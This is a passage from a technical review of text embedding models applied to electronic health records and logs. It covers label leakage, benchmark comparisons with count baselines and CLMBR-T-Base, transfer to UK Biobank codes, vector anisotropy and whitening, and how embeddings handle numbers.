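The earliest version used Markdown and listed the patient's hospital visits with their dates and durations. If the patient was still in hospital at the time of prediction, the text included the full length of the current stay, which was not yet known. One of the tasks was to predict whether that stay would exceed a week, so the text contained the answer.

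GTE-Qwen2-7B scored 0.844 on operational outcomes with the duration in the text and 0.771 after the correction. The average over the other three groups stayed at about 0.75, so nearly all of the fall in the overall score, from 0.774 to 0.755, came from this group. If the group's whole drop came from the length-of-stay task, one of its three tasks, the AUROC for that task fell by about 0.22.

The leak helped some models more than others. BERT base's overall average changed by only 0.002 between the two versions. A leak like this can change the ranking of models as well as raise their scores, because the models that read the text best gain the most from it.

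Serialisation makes such mistakes easy. A column called "length of stay" would look suspicious in a table next to a length-of-stay label, but it is easily overlooked as half a line in brackets in a text of several thousand tokens. The most reliable check is to find out when the hospital's system filled in each field, since a row with an early date may contain values added later. Removing one kind of entry at a time also helps. In the journal version, leaving out all visit entries changes the operational score only from 0.797 to 0.796, so those entries no longer reveal the label.

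### Results with a newer model and better counts

The journal version, *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026), switched to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the plain list and 8,192 tokens. This model averaged 0.769, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.744 to 0.794. In paired tests on the individual tasks, it was significantly better than CLMBR-T-Base on three, significantly worse on two and not significantly different on ten. Smaller versions averaged 0.759 at 4 billion parameters and 0.727 at 0.6 billion. The best encoder-based model, BioClinicalBERT, a BERT trained further on biomedical and clinical text, averaged 0.705. *Author Correction* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) revised that figure from 0.702 and fixed several others, but none of the averages in the table above changed.

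The count baseline improved more than any text model did. The earlier versions counted only occurrences of each concept and its broader and narrower terms. For the journal version, Hegselmann and colleagues added measured values, sorted into ten ranges, which raised the baseline's average score from 0.719 to 0.746. Separately, splitting the counts into four time periods raised it to 0.756, and all the additions together raised it to 0.777. Qwen3-Embedding-8B won significantly on two tasks and lost on three against this stronger baseline, so the May 2025 result, in which embeddings clearly beat counts, depended on a weak baseline.

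As in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, boosted trees suited ordinary features better than embeddings, and here the choice of head decides which representation comes out ahead:

| Representation | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| Counts with values and time periods | 0.728 | 0.777 |

Embeddings have an advantage over counts when labels are scarce. With eight positive and eight negative examples per task, Qwen3-Embedding-8B significantly beat counts on eight of the 15 tasks and lost on none. With 64 of each, it won on one and lost on two. The number of labelled patients is therefore probably a better guide to choosing between the two than the averages on the full data.

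Concatenating the vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B and CLMBR-T-Base gave 0.788, the best result in the journal version. The two models, one trained on web text and the other on hospital codes, apparently capture partly different information.

### What changing the text did

Hegselmann and colleagues also varied the text while keeping Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the logistic regression the same. The table gives the AUROC for each group of tasks.

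| Text | Operational | Lab results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, latest entry per code | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| Same, with dates and times | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| List, first entry per code | 0.761 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.676 | 0.721 |
| Same, with dates and times | 0.746 | 0.703 | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.703 |
| Markdown | 0.773 | 0.859 | 0.725 | 0.694 | 0.763 |
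| JSON | 0.773 | 0.858 | 0.736 | 0.690 | 0.764 |
| YAML | 0.773 | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.761 |
| XML | 0.771 | 0.862 | 0.726 | 0.676 | 0.759 |

Format made little difference. The same hand-prepared content written in Markdown, JSON, YAML and XML produced averages within 0.005 of each other. XML had the lowest average, probably because its tags use up tokens that could have held medical information.

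The hand-prepared content took more work to produce than the plain list and was no better on average. It gives the last three values of 24 common measurements, leaves out implausible values, and labels many of the rest as low, normal or high. It helped with laboratory results, where the score rose from 0.842 to 0.859 in Markdown. The labels are a plausible reason, but the Markdown text also differs from the list in its order, headings and number of values, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. The section on numbers covers whether an embedding captures a value that has no label.

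The choice of which entries to keep in the text mattered far more. Keeping the first entry for each code instead of the latest lowered performance by 0.048 on average and by 0.127 on laboratory results. This is unsurprising, because a patient's first haemoglobin value may be decades old. For new diagnoses, keeping the first entry worked slightly better, but the difference is well within the uncertainty.

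Adding dates did not help, even though time is useful for these tasks. Splitting the counts into time periods gave boosted trees one of their largest gains. Dates had less to add when the text listed the latest entries, because that list already favours recent information. But when the text listed only the first entries, only dates could distinguish recent events from old ones, and adding them still lowered the score from 0.721 to 0.703. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, at least, did not make good use of dates written in a list, and the section on dates discusses why.

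Qwen3-Embedding-8B takes an instruction describing the task before the record, and this instruction had a surprisingly large effect. For anaemia, it ended with the query "has the patient anemia". The average score fell from 0.769 to 0.746 with one general instruction for all tasks, and to 0.740 with none. Most of the loss came from the tasks on laboratory results, where the score fell from 0.842 to 0.756 without an instruction. Each token in this model draws on the tokens before it, and the record's embedding is the vector of a marker at the end. A question at the start can therefore lead the model to give more weight to the relevant lines.

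The text model tied with CLMBR-T-Base with the help of a task-specific instruction, which CLMBR-T-Base did not receive. Without an instruction, the text model trails by 0.029. Task-specific instructions also remove one of the main advantages of frozen embeddings, which is that one vector per record can serve every task, so Hegselmann and colleagues had to compute 1,161,412 embeddings instead of 406,379.

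They then removed one type of information at a time. Leaving out laboratory results lowered the average to 0.746. Leaving out demographics, visits, conditions, medications or procedures changed the average by at most 0.004, because the types overlap. An insulin prescription, for example, gives much the same information as a diabetes diagnosis. Texts with only conditions, only medications or only procedures scored between 0.708 and 0.717. Laboratory results alone scored 0.750, and on the laboratory tasks they scored 0.856, against 0.842 for the full record.

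None of these variants gave the model the codes alone, so there is no direct comparison of codes and descriptions on the same records. The support for using descriptions comes from the reasoning above and from the method's performance with another country's codes.

### Longer texts can make the vector worse

Cutting the list off at different lengths produced these averages:

| Maximum tokens | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | GTE-Qwen2-7B | LLM2Vec-Llama-3.1-8B |
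|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.741 | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| 1,024 | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| 4,096 | 0.772 | 0.760 | 0.742 |
| 8,192 | 0.769 | 0.737 | 0.725 |

The three models are about equally good up to 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the two older ones get worse as they receive more of the record, although both accept inputs of 32,000 tokens or more. The newer Qwen model leads at 8,192 tokens because it handles long inputs better, and GTE-Qwen2-7B matches the newer model's best score with half the text. A model's stated maximum length is therefore a poor guide to how much of a record to include. Trying several lengths on validation data is better, especially as shorter texts also take less compute to process.

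Restricting the record to a recent period had a similar effect. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did best with the last year of data (0.772) and GTE-Qwen2-7B with the last month (0.756). LLM2Vec-Llama-3.1-8B did equally well with the last week and the last month (0.747). The count baseline did best with the full history. With only the last hour, every method fell to between 0.650 and 0.667. A shorter period also means a shorter text, so these results don't show whether the embedding models did worse on longer histories because of the old events or because of the text's length.

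BERT-style models accept only 512 tokens, so Hegselmann and colleagues cut each record into up to 16 pieces, embedded them separately and either averaged the vectors or joined them end to end. Limited input can't fully explain why these models did worse, because Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 0.741 from a single 512-token piece, while BioClinicalBERT reached 0.705 from all 16. The instructions may explain part of the gap, since the BERT-style models got none.

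The MEME approach divides the record by type of data instead of by length. With a linear head replacing MEME's own method of combining the vectors, it raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score from 0.769 to 0.776, while BioClinicalBERT's was almost unchanged at 0.702. It is an easy variant to try on a long record with clearly separate parts.

### Moving to another country's codes

Simon Lee, who worked on MEME, told UCLA Health that turning records into text makes the approach more portable than existing healthcare AI systems. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this idea on the UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. The researchers used the records of 387,464 people, up to the day each joined the study, to predict hospital admission, death and the onset of 23 diseases within a year. The records contained diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures but no laboratory values.

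CLMBR-T-Base has learned vectors for only 26,249 codes, while the British records use 50,702. The team spent about two weeks matching the two sets, first directly and then through tables of equivalent and broader terms. They found counterparts for 7,969 of the British codes, or 16 per cent. These covered a quarter of the recorded events, and the rest were left out of the model's input. A text embedding model doesn't need this matching, because it can embed the description of a code that was not in its training data.

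| Method | Death | Hospital admission | New diagnoses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.811 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.751 |
| Same, only codes CLMBR-T-Base can use | 0.806 | 0.687 | 0.736 | 0.743 |
| CLMBR-T-Base | 0.801 | 0.689 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.778 | 0.675 | 0.705 | 0.719 |
| Counts, boosted trees | 0.780 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 0.708 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat CLMBR-T-Base significantly on six of the 25 tasks and lost on none. When Hegselmann and colleagues restricted Qwen to the codes that CLMBR-T-Base could use, it won on only two. Qwen's wider vocabulary thus explains about half of the 0.015 difference in the average. The rest may come from factors such as Qwen's size, its instructions, or the testing of CLMBR-T-Base away from the hospital whose records it was trained on.

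The vocabulary effect is surprisingly small. Losing three quarters of the events lowered Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score by only 0.008, which is consistent with the overlap between types of information in the Stanford records. Unknown codes could lower the score much more in a dataset where each event contains different information, such as a log in which one rare message indicates the fault.

Counts did best on hospital admission, which had almost 23,000 positive training examples, and badly on rare diseases. For abdominal aortic aneurysm, with 17 positive examples, they trailed the embeddings by 0.346. Boosted trees can learn little from 17 cases, so part of that gap may come from the classifier rather than the counts.

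### What it costs to embed whole records

On eight Nvidia H200 processors, CLMBR-T-Base encoded the EHRSHOT benchmark in 6 minutes and 4 seconds. Qwen3-Embedding-8B took 21 hours and 49 minutes, about 216 times as long, for the same average score. The 0.6-billion-parameter version still took more than five hours. In the UK Biobank, the 8-billion-parameter model took 4 hours and 47 minutes for a single task, and each further task with its own instruction requires another run. However, training CLMBR-T-Base required access to millions of private patient records, and the model would need new training to learn new codes.

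Adapting the text model did not improve the score with 128 positive and 128 negative examples per task. Frozen Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.733, a version with a small set of additional trained weights scored 0.717, and a text-generating Qwen3 model trained in the same way to answer "Yes" or "No" scored 0.719. Hegselmann and colleagues could tune the settings for only some of the tasks, so more careful training might change the order.

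### Embedding each code once

Most of the computation goes into processing the same descriptions repeatedly in different patients' records. GRASP avoids this by embedding each medical code individually and training a transformer on the embeddings to make predictions. The primary paper is *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions* (title shortened), by Kirchler, Ferro, Lorenzini and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). According to Hegselmann and colleagues, this combination improves generalisation from one dataset to another.

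In a design of this kind, the text model embeds each code's description once, and a lookup table stores the vectors. A patient's record becomes a series of these vectors, which the transformer uses to predict an outcome. CLMBR-T-Base also takes a series of code vectors as input, but it learned them from hospital records and has none for an unfamiliar code. A hospital abroad can embed the descriptions of its own codes and use the same transformer. A new code for a known disease should get a vector close to that of the old code.

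At ten tokens per description, the 50,702 codes in the UK Biobank come to about half a million tokens, while writing out all 387,464 records at the maximum length would take up to 3.2 billion tokens for each task. The record also no longer has to fit into the text model's input, so there is less reason to keep only one entry per code.

However, the transformer must be trained on patient records, which takes far more data than fitting logistic regression to a few dozen examples. A description such as "Haemoglobin" gets the same vector whether the result was 9.1 or 14, so the model must receive measured values separately. Good results abroad don't by themselves prove that the descriptions' meaning was responsible, because many codes may be the same in both countries. The random-vector control from *PORTER* would distinguish these explanations, because it preserves only exact matches.

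## Checking whether the vectors have collapsed together

Some models give any two inputs a cosine similarity close to the maximum of 1. If the payment line and a log line about a full disk score 0.93 with such a model, the score doesn't show that they are a close match. People say that such vectors have collapsed, but they use the word for three different problems.

In anisotropy, all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, so every pair looks similar, whether or not the records are related. In dimensional collapse, the vectors differ along only a few directions, even though each has hundreds of numbers. Vectors can also be nearly identical because the records share most of their wording. In that case, the model may be representing the text accurately, and the problem is in the text itself.

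Templated records are prone to this last problem. Suppose we ignore attention and give each token a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. If two records each contain 27 different tokens and share 24 of them, their averaged vectors have a similarity of 24/27, or 0.89. If the records are 200 tokens long and differ in only three, the similarity is 197/200, or 0.985. Those three tokens may include the one value that matters, but each additional shared token reduces that value's effect on the average.

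### Why unrelated records can score 0.9

A small calculation shows what a common direction does to cosine similarity. Let every vector be the sum of a shared part of length 3, the same for all records, and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Each vector has length √(9 + 1) = √10. In the product of two vectors, the shared parts contribute 3 × 3 = 9 and the individual parts contribute the cosine of the angle between them:

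```
cos(x, y) = (9 + cosine between the individual parts) / 10
```

Scores range only from 0.8, for two records with opposite individual parts, to 1, for two with the same individual part. Two unrelated records score 0.9.

If the individual parts average to zero over the dataset, the mean of all vectors equals the shared part. Subtracting the mean leaves only the individual parts, so unrelated records then score 0 and opposite records score −1.

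The order of the pairs hasn't changed, so a search for the nearest records returns the same results as before, but only because all the individual parts have the same length. Suppose one candidate has an individual part in the same direction as the query's but three times as long, and another has an unrelated part half as long as the query's. The related candidate scores 0.89 and the unrelated one 0.94, so the search ranks the unrelated one first. After subtracting the mean, the related candidate scores 1 and the unrelated one 0.

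Averaging can bring the vectors of long records even closer together. Suppose a record has n passages, each with the shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1. The average keeps the shared part at length 3, but unrelated individual parts partly cancel, which shrinks their average to a length of about 1/√n. Two unrelated records then score 9/(9 + 1/n), which is 0.9 for one passage, 0.989 for ten and 0.999 for a hundred. If all the passages in a record have the same individual part, nothing cancels and the score stays at 0.9 however long the record is.

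Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, using experiments that vary length and content separately. The main predictor of severe concentration was semantic shift rather than length itself. Semantic shift is how far the content changes and spreads out within a text, so a hospital record that moves from blood tests to prescriptions to X-rays has a lot of it. Such shifts may partly explain why two of the models Hegselmann and colleagues tested did worse with longer texts, though prediction scores don't measure collapse directly.

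### Three measurements

The quickest check is the mean cosine similarity of random pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 pairs. It also divides the length of the mean vector by the mean length of the vectors, which requires no pairs. In the example above, this ratio is 3/√10, or about 0.95. When all vectors have the same length, the square of this ratio is almost exactly the mean cosine, which is 0.9 here.

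The mean cosine shows a common direction but says little about how many dimensions the vectors use. For that, subtract the mean, find the variance λ along each principal direction of the data, and compute the participation ratio:

```
PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λd)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λd²)
```

Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4²/4 = 4. If one direction has variance 97 and the other three have 1 each, the ratio is 100²/9,412, or 1.06, so the vectors vary almost entirely along one direction. The calculation subtracts the mean first, so a direction shared by all the vectors doesn't lower the ratio by itself, and anisotropic vectors can still vary along many dimensions.

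A low ratio is sometimes caused by the records rather than the model. The HDFS log has 16 templates, and if the values in the messages barely changed the vectors, the vectors would form 16 tight clusters. The centers of 16 clusters span at most 15 dimensions around their mean, so the ratio could not be much above 15 with any model. The sample size also limits the ratio, which can't exceed 99 for 100 records.

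The mean cosine can also be low when the vectors within each template have nearly collapsed together. With 16 equally common templates, a random pair comes from the same template only one time in 16. If messages from the same template score 0.99 and messages from different ones score 0.3, the mean is only 0.34, even though the vectors within each template are almost indistinguishable. A separate mean for pairs from the same template is therefore useful for detecting this problem.

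The most informative check uses pairs whose relationship someone already knows. Collect records that should match, such as the same fault in two wordings, and records that should not, such as two messages from one template where a different value means a different fault. Then look at whether the true match ranks above the others. The non-matches must include records with nearly the same wording, because separating a payment failure from a full disk is easy. (An experiment on neighbouring numbers in one sentence, in the next section, is a test of this kind.)

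### Where the common direction comes from

The finding goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which compared the vectors of individual words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older language model. In almost every layer of all three models, randomly chosen words had a mean similarity clearly above 0. In GPT-2, the mean was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth and close to 1 in the last.

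Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity between random pairs of words from every similarity before interpreting it, and the same reasoning applies just as well to records. If random pairs have an average similarity of 0.99, a similarity of 0.95 between a word's vectors in different sentences means those vectors are unusually far apart, even though 0.95 on its own would suggest that the word means much the same everywhere.

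Researchers still disagree about the cause. An early explanation is that it comes from rare tokens. When a model learns to predict the right token, each update also pushes down the tokens that didn't occur. Rare tokens are almost never the right one, so their vectors drift together in one direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this explanation in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, using models that read characters or bytes, which should have little trouble with rare tokens. These models were also anisotropic, some of them more so, as were speech models and most vision models built on attention. Godey and colleagues propose that attention itself causes the anisotropy, because a shared drift helps it concentrate on a few tokens.

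Machina and Mercer (2024) give a counterexample in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. The larger Pythia models use attention, but their vectors spread out evenly. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) returns to token frequency. In two families of text generators, the vectors of common tokens moved less during later training than those of rare ones (a correlation of about −0.5), but in the encoder-based EuroBERT models the relationship was weak or absent.

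*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) finds that as few as one to three "rogue" dimensions with extreme values often dominate the similarity between two vectors, even though these are not the dimensions that matter most to the model's behaviour. Rescaling every dimension to the same spread largely corrects for this.

Fortunately, a practitioner doesn't need to settle the cause, because the measurements above work on any model's output.

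### Clinical documents and the effect of retrieval training

*Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (Mikkelsen, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements on specialised text. Mikkelsen tested 13 configurations of 11 models on three sets of 100 clinical documents: medical transcriptions, published case reports and notes written by a language model. Each query had one correct document and scored 1 if that document ranked first, 1/2 if second and so on, and 0 if it was outside the top ten. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these scores.

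The three encoders not trained for retrieval had mean cosines of 0.926 (BERT), 0.930 (ClinicalBERT) and 0.958 (BioBERT, which was trained further on biomedical text). Phi-3-mini, a text generator, had a mean of 0.974. Most of the models trained for retrieval had means between 0.65 and 0.92. BioLORD, whose training explicitly rewards spread-out vectors, had the lowest mean, 0.300.

Training on medical text improved retrieval much less than changing the training objective did. BERT scored 0.25. Two models with the same architecture did better: BioBERT, trained on medical text, scored 0.40, and BGE, trained contrastively on general text, scored 0.87. Of two models based on Mistral-7B, both using average pooling, the biomedical one scored 0.42 and the general one trained for retrieval scored 0.66. The models also differ in training data and other details, so these comparisons don't completely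 isolate the effect of the objective. The ranking of the BERT-sized models was almost the same on larger sets of 400 and 500 documents.

Retrieval training mostly affects the last layers of the network. In the fourth of BGE's 12 layers, MRR was only 0.11, and by the last layer the participation ratio had grown 2.6-fold from its lowest point. Pipelines that take vectors from a middle layer would lose this effect. Across layers, the participation ratio followed retrieval quality more closely than the mean cosine did in nine of 11 configurations.

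On the same queries, the keyword ranking method BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF, scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on the three sets. The best embedding model averaged 0.88.

### Whitening

Subtracting the mean removes a common direction but leaves the variances as they are. Whitening also rescales the vectors so that every direction varies equally. Mikkelsen used this form:

```
x′ = U (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)
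```

Here μ is the mean of the document vectors, the columns of U are the principal directions of the data, and Λ holds the variance along each. The formula expresses x − μ in those directions, divides each component by its standard deviation, and rotates the result back. The small constant ε prevents division by values close to zero. Mikkelsen then scaled each vector to length 1 and applied the same transformation to the queries. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) gives a simpler version that omits ε and the final rotation. The rotation does not affect cosine similarity.

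If one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1, whitening divides the first by 10 and multiplies the second by 10. A payment amount that barely affects the original vector can then affect a search as much as the topic does. But whitening also amplifies a small direction that contains only noise.

Mikkelsen fitted the transformation on 80 documents at a time and tested it on the other 20. The table lists the results from the largest gain to the largest loss.

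| Model | Trained for retrieval? | Mean cosine | MRR before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral, as intended | yes | 0.546 | 0.318 | +0.304 |
| ClinicalBERT | no | 0.930 | 0.229 | +0.207 |
| BERT | no | 0.926 | 0.250 | +0.200 |
| BioBERT | no | 0.958 | 0.396 | +0.196 |
| BioMistral | no | 0.65–0.92 | 0.424 | +0.161 |
| Phi-3-mini | no | 0.974 | 0.523 | +0.160 |
| E5-Mistral, average pooling, no instruction | yes | 0.751 | 0.663 | +0.066 |
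| BioLORD | yes | 0.300 | 0.798 | −0.021 |
| MedCPT | yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.816 | −0.045 |
| BGE | yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.872 | −0.046 |
| Nomic, no prefix | yes | 0.638 | 0.867 | −0.049 |
| GTE | yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.879 | −0.050 |
| Nomic | yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.862 | −0.051 |

Mikkelsen summarises this as gains of 0.066 to 0.304 for models not trained for retrieval and losses of 0.021 to 0.051 for those that were. However, both ends of the first range belong to E5-Mistral, which did have retrieval training. He counts it with the first group because of how its vectors responded to whitening, so the split is partly true by definition. The five models with no retrieval training gained 0.160 to 0.207. Even after whitening, none of them matched a model from the bottom half of the table.

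The sizes of the gains and losses are less certain than the overall pattern. Eighty documents determine at most 79 directions, but the vectors have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so the results in the remaining directions depend on the choice of ε. Varying ε changed some models' scores by as much as 0.75 and turned several gains into losses or losses into gains, though the models in the lower half of the table had losses at every setting.

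Fitting a whitening transform reliably takes at least as many documents as dimensions. Log datasets easily have that many rows, but a million messages from 16 templates may contain far fewer independent examples. Whitening also worked less well on the notes written by a language model, which had a much smaller vocabulary and more uniform wording. Mikkelsen attributes this to noise in directions that hardly vary, and templated records probably have many such directions. Rescaling each dimension separately, as Timkey and van Schijndel suggest, is a safer first attempt, because with 768 dimensions it requires estimating 768 variances instead of the 295,296 distinct entries of a full covariance matrix.

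### When a high average cosine matters

The table also shows that the mean cosine can be a poor guide to retrieval quality. E5-Mistral has a lower mean cosine when used as intended than with average pooling and no instruction, but its retrieval score is also less than half as high when used as intended. BioLORD's vectors are the most spread out of all, but BGE's retrieve better.

There are good reasons to think anisotropy is often harmless. A part shared by all the vectors leaves the ranking unchanged when their individual parts have similar lengths. It also makes no difference to logistic regression, because subtracting the same vector from every record only changes the model's constant term. Spreading vectors evenly in all directions isn't clearly desirable either, since useful vectors form clusters. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that full isotropy can conflict with clustering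 and linear classification. Gao and colleagues found that anisotropy harmed retrieval only when strong semantic shift within the texts caused it.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, finds that cosine similarity fails when a single coordinate holds too much of the variance. He tested 19 models on seven datasets of sentence pairs and called a model "crowded" if one coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the total variance. For the nine crowded models, the best of 18 alternative measures improved the rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.055 over cosine similarity, compared with 0.001 for the ten other models. Most of the improvement on crowded models came from measures that limit the influence of extreme coordinates, for example by comparing the coordinates' ranks.

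GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with one coordinate holding 41 per cent of the variance. Its vectors used only about two of their 768 dimensions, and random pairs of sentences had a mean cosine of 0.996. Across all 19 models, the largest coordinate's share of the variance had a correlation of 0.95 with the benefit of switching measures, compared with 0.69 for the mean cosine.

To test whether the dominant directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the top ten from each model's vectors. On the crowded models, cosine similarity's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, whereas removing ten random directions changed very little. On the other models, the correlation fell by 0.014 because the main directions carried meaning. This agrees with Mikkelsen's result for whitening. The two results also agree on E5-Mistral, which Parupudi found to be crowded despite its training.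 Multilingual BERT, however, was well spread without any retrieval training. Measuring the vectors is therefore safer than relying on a model's description.

A high average similarity always matters when the threshold is fixed. In the worked example, an anomaly detector that scores records as 1 minus similarity would give an unrelated record 0.1 and an opposite one 0.2. An alarm set at 0.3, perhaps because that worked with another model, would never go off. The threshold has to be based on similarities measured with the same model on the same kind of record.

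| Result of the checks | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| High mean cosine, known pairs rank correctly | Leave the vectors alone and set thresholds from the data |
| High mean cosine, known pairs rank badly | Subtract the mean and test again |
| Few dimensions in use or one dominant coordinate, known pairs rank badly | Rescale each dimension, try whitening, or switch to a model trained for retrieval |
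| Known pairs rank badly only within a template | Cut shared wording from the text, or keep the important values as separate columns |

### Evidence from code, tables and logs

Almost all of these measurements come from prose. The closest evidence on whitening for other material is on program code. Mikkelsen cites experiments by Diera and colleagues on three code models, in which standard whitening helped the pre-trained versions and hurt the versions with contrastive training. Results on clinical documents split the same way.

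In *Beyond Row-Level Prediction*, Younes, Ghoorchian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the similarity of two tables' embeddings reflects how much the tables have in common. They cut overlapping pieces out of larger tables, wrote each piece as comma-separated text, and embedded it with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. On synthetic tables, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the true overlap was 0.28. Hashing, which assigns each fragment of text to a numbered slot and counts the fragments in each slot, reached 0.54 on the same text and 0.59 on a summary of the columns.

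The MiniLM vectors hardly moved when the content changed. After Younes and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns, added noise to the values or masked some of them, the similarity between a piece's old and new vectors was still 0.97 to 0.99. With hashed text, noise lowered the similarity to 0.65. Younes and colleagues consider MiniLM's stability an advantage, because someone looking for duplicate tables wants to find them despite small errors. It would be a serious weakness in an alarm that should react to a changed value.

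These vectors had not collapsed completely, since a search with them still found related tables among the top five results 88 per cent of the time. Shared wording plausibly explains the weak link with overlap, because pieces of one table have many column names and much of their formatting in common. But the experiment covers whole tables rather than single rows, and a similarity of 0.98 is hard to interpret without the average for unrelated tables.

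Another result from Younes and colleagues suggests that pooling can hide information the model has computed. ConTextTab, a model trained to make predictions from tables, produces a vector for every cell. Averaging these vectors gave a correlation with overlap of 0.04. Training a small network to combine the same vectors, while keeping ConTextTab frozen, raised the correlation to between 0.43 and 0.50.

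No comparable measurements seem to exist for log messages, although shared wording should cause the most trouble there because a few templates are repeated millions of times.

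## Testing whether the vectors register numbers

Suppose a lost decimal point changes the amount in the payment line from 120.50 to 12050 and leaves the words unchanged. A fraud alarm and a search for similar incidents should both treat the two lines very differently, but a text embedding model may give them nearly identical vectors.

### Why a hundredfold error can be a small change

*Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey by Ni (2026), lists tokenisation among the main causes of poor number handling. Some tokenisers, including the one for the Llama 3 models, group up to three digits into one token. If the grouping runs from left to right, 120.50 becomes "120", "." and "50", while 12050 becomes "120" and "50". The hundredfold increase removes only the full stop, but lowering the amount by 51 cents, to 119.99, replaces two of the three tokens.

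The simplified model from the section on collapse, without attention and with every distinct token at right angles to all the others, shows the effect on the averaged vector. Of the tokens in the payment line, four occur twice and 19 occur once, so the squared length of their sum is 4 × 2² + 19 = 35. The similarities to the original line are then:

```
120.50 → 12050     34 / √(35 × 34) = 0.99
120.50 → 119.99    33 / 35         = 0.94
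```

The trivial change moves the vector further than the serious one. A real model also uses position and context, so its distances will differ from these, but nothing in the tokeniser ensures that the serious change will move the vector further.

Training could correct this, because the model learns a vector for each token. However, it learns these vectors from the contexts in which tokens appear, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that those contexts reveal little about a number's value. Many numbers are also rare, and it is unclear how many examples of 153 a model would need to learn how it differs from 154. Contrastive training adds little, since it mostly teaches the model to give similar vectors to texts on the same topic.

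The surrounding words then weaken the effect of whatever the model has learned about numbers. *NumColBERT* (Fujimaki and Kato, 2026) describes the same problem in search engines that compare texts token by token. A condition such as "over 500 GB" takes up only one or two tokens, so good matches among the other words can outweigh a plainly wrong number.

### A thousand questions about size

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of text embedding models in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. They started with real questions about financial data, each containing one number and a comparison, such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. A language model wrote a mirrored version of each question ("below 200") and two answers that differ only in their number, for example 220 and 180. This produced 1,000 triples of a question, a right answer and a wrong answer. An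 embedding model gets a triple right if the question's vector has a higher cosine similarity to the right answer's vector than to the wrong answer's.

Deng and colleagues made 18 versions of the dataset with different number formats and tested 13 models on each, of which five were encoder-based, six were LLM-based and two were commercial. Mean accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The encoder-based models averaged 0.51 and the LLM-based ones 0.56.

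| Number format | Example | Mean accuracy (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit, divided by 10 | 0.8 | 61.6 | 74.2 |
| One digit with "percentage" | 8 percentage | 60.6 | 71.0 |
| One digit with a percent sign | 8% | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| One digit, divided by 100 | 0.08 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| One digit, divided by 1,000 | 0.008 | 56.3 | 65.1 |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| One digit, times 10 | 80 | 54.9 | 61.9 |
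| Two digits | 77 | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| Original: integers from 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9 | 53.7 |
| One digit, times 100 | 800 | 51.9 | 55.8 |
| One decimal place | 8.3 | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| Three decimal places | 8.868 | 51.1 | 54.5 |
| Four decimal places | 8.7713 | 50.8 | 54.9 |
| Three digits | 719 | 50.6 | 53.9 |
| One digit, times 1,000 | 8000 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
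| Four digits with a comma | 3,035 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0 | 52.3 |

On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that guesses will score between about 47 and 53 per cent in 95 out of 100 attempts, so most of the results in the lower half of the table are indistinguishable from guessing. The formats that work best involve only nine different values. An amount like 120.50 has five digits and two decimal places, so it is well within the range where the models fail.

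Accuracy falls as the number of significant figures rises, and Deng and colleagues attribute the pattern to this. But significant figures can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also drops from 55.9 per cent for 8 to 50.5 per cent for 8000, and both have one significant figure. Individual models do treat 8% and 0.08 differently, as Deng and colleagues conclude (Fin-E5 scores 67.9 on the first and 58.4 on the second), but the averages are only 1.4 points apart.

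The published version of the study, which Deng and colleagues presented at a conference in March 2026, includes more tests. When they multiplied or divided the numbers by 10³⁰, every model's accuracy was below 56 per cent. With 10 or 100 candidate answers instead of two, the best result was still about 53 per cent. Converting sums of money from dollars to yen lowered one model's accuracy from 56.2 to 51.1 per cent, plausibly because the same sum has more digits in yen.

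### A preference for the larger number

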